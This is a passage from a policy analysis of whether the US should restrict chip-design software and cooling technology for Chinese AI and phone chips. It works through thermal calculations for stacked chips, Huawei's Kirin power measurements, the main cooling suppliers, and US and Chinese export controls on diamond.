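The first argument for controlling design software is that three vendors supply most Chinese chip designers, and all three obeyed the 2025 letters. Customers also depend on continual updates, because each new manufacturing process needs new data and checks. According to Tom's Hardware, chipmakers trust a tool only after vendors have proved it on thousands of designs. In the JPEG results, the slowest path improved by almost 1,500 picoseconds with the same hardware model, which is further evidence that good software matters.

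These arguments are weakest for Huawei. It has designed and sold a folded phone chip after seven years on the Entity List, although nobody outside the company knows how much it relied on older American software. A new ban would mostly affect other Chinese designers, who have no comparable tools of their own. Some would probably become customers of Tau EDA, giving Huawei's tools the broad testing they lack.

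Dependence on foundry data can also favor Chinese software vendors. Synopsys and Cadence have an advantage at TSMC because they prepare their tools for its new processes in advance. But Chinese designers of AI chips increasingly have to use SMIC, which can share its data with Chinese vendors first. Huawei and Phlexing have been developing process design kits together since 2024.

Software is also easier to copy than a lithography machine, and a customer who defeats the licence check can keep running an old version indefinitely. This loophole helps a company on a mature process, but it is less useful for folding, where methods are changing quickly and old versions don't support the newest stacking rules.

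Open research supplies some of those methods. Jiang and colleagues' flow can use Yosys, a free synthesis program, and Wang and colleagues published their steps in enough detail for others to follow. Export controls generally do not cover published research. But Wang and colleagues ran their flow on American placement and routing software, so losing access to it would hurt Chinese researchers too. Futurum Group judges that no tools can yet treat stacked layers as one surface at the scale Huawei envisions, and expects building them to take much of the industry years.

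A ban would also reduce the revenue that funds the vendors' research. Before the 2025 letters, Synopsys earned about 16% of its revenue in China and Cadence about 12%. In September 2025 Synopsys said that the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China and partly blamed this for weak sales. Its shares fell by more than a third in a day. Some Chinese customers may have delayed projects or looked for other suppliers even after access returned, because the US government had shown that it could cut them off suddenly.

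Beijing can also retaliate. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them, which car makers and defence companies need. BIS sent the design software letters in May and withdrew them less than six weeks later. Within two weeks of the withdrawal, China gave its required approval for Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, whose programs simulate heat and stress. China could respond similarly to a new ban. When BIS restricted remote access in November, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said Washington had violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

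BIS could try a narrower rule that covers only software for spreading logic over bonded tiers, much as the 2022 limit covers only software for gate-all-around transistors. The vendors would lose little revenue, because few customers buy such tools yet. But Wang and colleagues produced their stacked layouts with general-purpose design software and their own additions. A rule limited to dedicated 3D tools would not cover that approach, and extending it to general-purpose software would bring back most of the costs of the 2025 ban.

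## Heat and cooling technology

Design software for a folded chip has to predict temperature as well as timing. In June TechInsights asked how Huawei was dealing with the heat in its folded chips, and He Tingbo answered in September with power measurements from the Kirin 9050 Pro. If stacked AI chips need cooling products that only a few companies can make, governments could restrict those products.

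### Why a stack runs hotter

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Most of the heat leaves through the back of the silicon into a cooler, and from there into air or liquid. The temperature of the transistors, known as the junction temperature, is roughly

junction temperature = coolant temperature + P × R

where P is the chip's power in watts and R is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees the transistors warm for each watt. A larger footprint gives heat a wider way out, so halving the footprint roughly doubles R. With a given cooler, the temperature therefore depends on power density, the power divided by the footprint.

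Nvidia's H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and a processor die of 814 square millimetres, which would give a power density of 0.86 watts per square millimetre if all the power went into that die. With coolant at 35 °C and a thermal resistance of 0.07 degrees per watt, a round value for illustration, the transistors would reach 84 °C. Stacking a second identical die on top would double the heat leaving through the same footprint and raise the temperature to 133 °C. Processors usually have to stay below about 105 °C, and DRAM below 95 °C, a limit that *A3D-MoE* (2025) takes from the industry's standard.

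Folding one die into two half-size tiers doubles its temperature rise, because the power stays the same while the thermal resistance doubles. A folded chip runs as cool as the flat one only if its power falls in proportion to its footprint.

The tier further from the cooler is hotter still, because its heat has to cross the bond and the wiring of both dies. In *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues at Peking University measured how well such a bond conducts heat. They polished a stack of six bonded dies at a shallow angle to expose the bonding layers at different depths. They then heated small spots with laser pulses and used a second beam to track how fast the heat drained away.

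The two layers of copper pads conducted far less heat than their copper content suggests. The upper layer, about a quarter copper, should have had a thermal conductivity of about 100 watts per metre per degree but had only 1.8 to 4.3. The lower layer, 4% copper, should have had about 20 but had 1.1 to 1.8. Chen and colleagues suspect that the joint itself, a poorly conducting insulator beside it and the small size of the copper structures reduced the conductivity.

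The two layers conduct heat poorly, but together they are only a micrometre thick, so at the H100's power density they would add about half a degree. The wiring layers are thicker, and would add about 4 degrees if those of both dies totalled 10 micrometres and conducted 2 watts per metre per degree, which are plausible round values. The cooler is a larger problem, since doubling the heat it must remove added 49 degrees in the example.

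Heat is also uneven across a die. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) describes an analysis of a commercial processor in which simply folding the design increased thermal stress, but dividing the circuits with heat in mind considerably reduced that increase.

### What Huawei measured

He compared blocks of the folded chip with the same blocks of the flat Kirin 9030 Pro at equal AI throughput, frame rate or benchmark score. Power density is power divided by the footprint of the two-tier stack, which is the right area for judging heat.

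| Block | Power | Clock speed | Supply voltage | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural processor (NPU) | −66% | −63% | 0.85 → 0.55 V | −73% |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | −58% | | 0.2 V lower | lower |
| Main CPU core | −41% | −9% | 0.2 V lower | slightly lower |
| Signal processor | −25% | | | +24% |

The signal processor is the exception because its footprint shrank by 40% while its power fell by only 25%, which raised its power density. He reports that the version in the 2027 chip uses 47% less power than the flat original and has a lower power density.

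She puts much of the saving down to shorter wires. The standard formula for the power that switching circuits use allows a check:

P = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. For the NPU, the lower voltage and clock speed alone would have cut power by about 84%. The measured cut was 66%, so the capacitance switched in each cycle must have grown about 2.2-fold. The new NPU has more arithmetic circuits and does 2.7 times as much work per cycle, so it switches about 19% less capacitance per operation.

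Lower voltage, by contrast, cut the energy per operation by 58%. Most of the saving therefore came from running a wider unit more slowly, and He's article also attributes more of the saving to lower voltage than to shorter wires. The split is approximate because the formula ignores leakage, the current that flows even when nothing switches. If leakage made up a tenth of the old NPU's power and did not change, the saving in capacitance would be 36%, still well below the 58% from lower voltage.

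The CPU result supports the same conclusion. If the old core ran at 1 volt, lowering the voltage by 0.2 volts and the clock speed by 9% would reduce power by 42%, enough to account for the whole saving without any contribution from shorter wires.

He writes that folding shrinks the NPU's footprint, but her figures, a 66% drop in power and a 73% drop in power density, imply that it grew by about a quarter. If the new NPU fills both tiers, it uses roughly 2.5 times as much silicon as the old one and has 2.4 times its peak speed. A designer with enough room could have built a similarly wide unit on a flat chip and kept most of the power saving.

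At full speed the heat advantage disappears. He says the folded NPU, GPU and CPU have higher power densities than their flat predecessors at that speed. The NPU needs 0.7 volts to reach its peak, and by the same formula it would draw about a third more power than the old one, at a power density about 5% higher.

Huawei also kept the first design cautious, putting the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily and avoiding stacking hot spots. The lower tier reportedly runs a few degrees warmer, and junction temperatures reportedly stay within their limits, but these claims are supported by power figures, not measured temperatures. No outside laboratory appears to have published a test of the power figures.

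### From phones to accelerators

A phone can do the same job while running slower and cooler, since its owner rarely needs peak speed for long. A data centre operator with too few AI chips wants to run each one near its limit, where the Kirin's blocks produced more heat per square millimetre than the flat ones.

If an Ascend designer copied the Kirin NPU's cooler setting, the chip would also need about 2.5 times as much silicon to reach a given speed. A wafer would then supply only 40% as much computing power.

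The Kirin figures also allow a rough estimate of how much speed stacking adds when the cooler stays the same. Between the folded NPU's two settings, speed falls by 59% and power, by the formula, by 74%. At that rate, halving a die's power reduces its speed by about 36%. If two stacked dies could release only as much heat as one, each would run at half its full power and about 64% of its full speed, so the pair would be about 1.3 times as fast as a single die. Side by side, the same two dies would be twice as fast as one, because each would have its own area of cooler. Without better cooling, then, stacking complete logic dies gives an AI chip designer little extra speed for the added silicon.

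When memory is stacked on a processor, the processor's heat has to pass through the memory dies, which tolerate less heat. *A3D-MoE* simulated a processor under a 12-layer stack, with and without advanced liquid cooling. It set the system's maximum power at the level where the DRAM reached 95 °C, so cooling determined how much arithmetic the chip could do.

Researchers at imec, a Belgian chip research institute, simulated an unusual way around this. In *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (2026), the memory dies stand on edge above the GPU, with cooling cavities between them. Stack height was the main limit on peak temperature, and cavities that conducted heat better allowed more designs to work. More bandwidth shortened simulated training time only until arithmetic speed became the limit. Both studies model chips that nobody has built, so their rankings of designs are more reliable than their temperature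 predictions.

Hotter transistors also leak more current, which produces more heat. This feedback is weak in a phone, where He puts leakage at about a tenth of the power, but a stack that draws hundreds of watts has less margin.

### Cooling products and who makes them

Every part of the path from the transistors to the coolant offers some room for improvement.

| Product | What it does | Examples of suppliers |
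|---|---|---|
| Thermal interface materials | fill the tiny gaps between chip, lid and cooler | Dow (US), Henkel (Germany), Shin-Etsu (Japan) |
| Diamond heat spreaders | carry heat sideways, away from hot spots | Element Six (UK), Coherent (US), several Chinese companies |
| Cold plates | pass liquid through a metal plate pressed onto the package | Asia Vital Components, Auras, Cooler Master (Taiwan), Envicool (China) |
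| In-chip channels | pass liquid through grooves in the silicon itself | Corintis (Switzerland), mostly still in development |
| Thermal simulation | predicts temperatures before manufacture | Synopsys through Ansys, Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany), COMSOL (Sweden) |

Cold plates remove most of the heat in today's largest systems, and Chinese companies already make them. Air cooling cannot practically remove the heat from an Atlas 950 cabinet, which draws roughly 100 kilowatts.

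Diamond conducts heat roughly ten times as well as silicon, but replacing 0.3 millimetres of silicon behind the H100's transistors with diamond would lower the average temperature by only about 2 °C, because most of the thermal resistance lies further along the heat's path. Diamond helps more at hot spots, where it spreads the heat over a wider area before it reaches the cooler. The joint between diamond and silicon also resists heat flow, and a poor joint can cancel the benefit.

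In-chip channels shorten the heat's path further by bringing the liquid within a fraction of a millimetre of the transistors. Microsoft said in 2025 that channels it had tested with Corintis removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates. Such channels suit the outer face of a two-tier chip but would be much harder to use between the tiers, because a channel tens of micrometres deep would separate circuits that folding is meant to bring within a few micrometres of each other.

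Simulation helps designers choose between these options, but its accuracy depends on the material data. Assuming textbook copper values for the bonding layers in Chen and colleagues' sample would have overstated their thermal conductivity by a factor of at least 11. Chinese laboratories can now measure the conductivity of such layers themselves.

### Controls on diamond

None of the main US chip rules since 2022 names interface materials, cold plates or in-chip channels. Diamond is the only cooling material that both governments have put on their lists, and neither did so mainly to control AI chip cooling.

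The US control on diamond for semiconductors dates from August 2022, in the same rule as the limit on software for gate-all-around transistors. The rule put into effect a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) cites concern about military electronics, because devices made from diamond could work at higher voltages and temperatures than today's.

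The rule added diamond to three entries. ECCN 3C001 covers substrates with layers of diamond grown on them, 3C005 covers diamond substrates and unfinished pieces with a resistivity above 10,000 ohm-centimetres, and 3C006 covers the substrates in 3C005 with further layers grown on top. Entry 3E003 already covered the technology for making diamond substrates for electronic components. Exports to China need a licence. Base's *ECCN 3C005*, an unofficial copy of the control list, still included diamond in April 2026.

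It is unclear how far this control applies to cooling. Pure diamond easily exceeds the resistivity limit, but a finished heat spreader, cut to size and coated with metal, is arguably not a "semiconductor substrate". Another part of 3C005 covers high-resistivity polycrystalline substrates with a single-crystal silicon layer on the surface, if that layer was not grown in place. A polycrystalline diamond wafer with a thin sheet of silicon bonded to it seems to fit that description, and it is one way to put diamond directly behind a chip's transistors. The entry may therefore cover some of the most advanced uses of diamond in cooling but not ordinary heat spreaders.

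China makes most of the world's synthetic diamond and has built up its own controls in three steps:

- In September 2024 it began requiring licences for synthetic diamond technology and for certain machines, according to IEA's *Export Controls on Antimony and Other Items* (2025). Enviliance lists large presses that work at 5 gigapascals or more, and microwave-plasma machines of more than 10 kilowatts, which grow diamond from gas. CISTEC's *2024年12月1日より廃止の公告* (2024) shows that China repealed this notice on 1 December 2024. Its unified control list took effect the same day, and licensing continued.

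- On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced its controls on HBM, China banned exports of superhard materials, gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) gives the text in English.

- On 9 October 2025 it announced licences for exports of diamond products to any country. China's Ministry of Commerce's *公布对超硬材料相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2025) lists diamond powder, crystals of up to 500 micrometres except those for jewellery, fine wire saws, certain grinding wheels and the plasma-jet equipment and technology for growing diamond. Finished heat spreaders are not on the list.

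The October 2025 controls have never been in force. China suspended them on 7 November 2025, the day before they were due to start, according to ChemRadar's *China Temporarily Suspends Export Controls on Key Raw Materials* (2025). In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026).

China has also suspended the ban on sales to the United States until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the general licensing requirements and the ban on exports to American military users remain (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January, so both suspensions could change within weeks.

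### Cooling as a control point

The case for restricting cooling technology is that stacked AI chips depend heavily on it. Based on the Kirin figures, two stacked dies are estimated to be about 1.3 times as fast as a single die if the cooler is unchanged, and could be twice as fast if the cooler removes twice the heat. A control could also take effect before Huawei starts folding its AI chips around 2030.

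A Chinese designer without better cooling can put the dies side by side instead of stacking them, as Huawei already does in the Ascend 910C, or run them more slowly. These options use more space or silicon, or reduce speed, but neither requires a foreign supplier. Denying China cooling products would make stacking less attractive without reducing the number of dies that SMIC makes.

There are also too many suppliers for a ban to work. Interface materials come from several countries, and Chinese companies make cold plates, which are precisely machined pieces of metal, for their own supernodes. Data centres everywhere buy the same products, so the main effect of a ban would be that foreign suppliers lose their Chinese customers. Thermal simulation software has fewer suppliers, but controlling it would have much the same drawbacks as the 2025 ban on design software.

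In-chip cooling channels are the only technology in the table that could still become a narrow control point, because few companies have shown that they work and they would help stacked chips most. It is too early to write a good export rule for them. Nobody yet sells the technology in volume, Chinese chipmakers already have machines that etch deep holes in silicon, and much of the know-how is in published research.

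Diamond is a poor target for US export controls because China has the stronger position. Broader US controls would block little that Chinese companies cannot buy at home, while China could let its own suspended controls take effect. Those would restrict the diamond powder, fine saws and grinding wheels that factories outside China use to cut, thin and polish hard materials, including semiconductor wafers. The existing US control on diamond substrates is worth keeping for its military purpose, but it does little to limit the cooling of Chinese AI chips.
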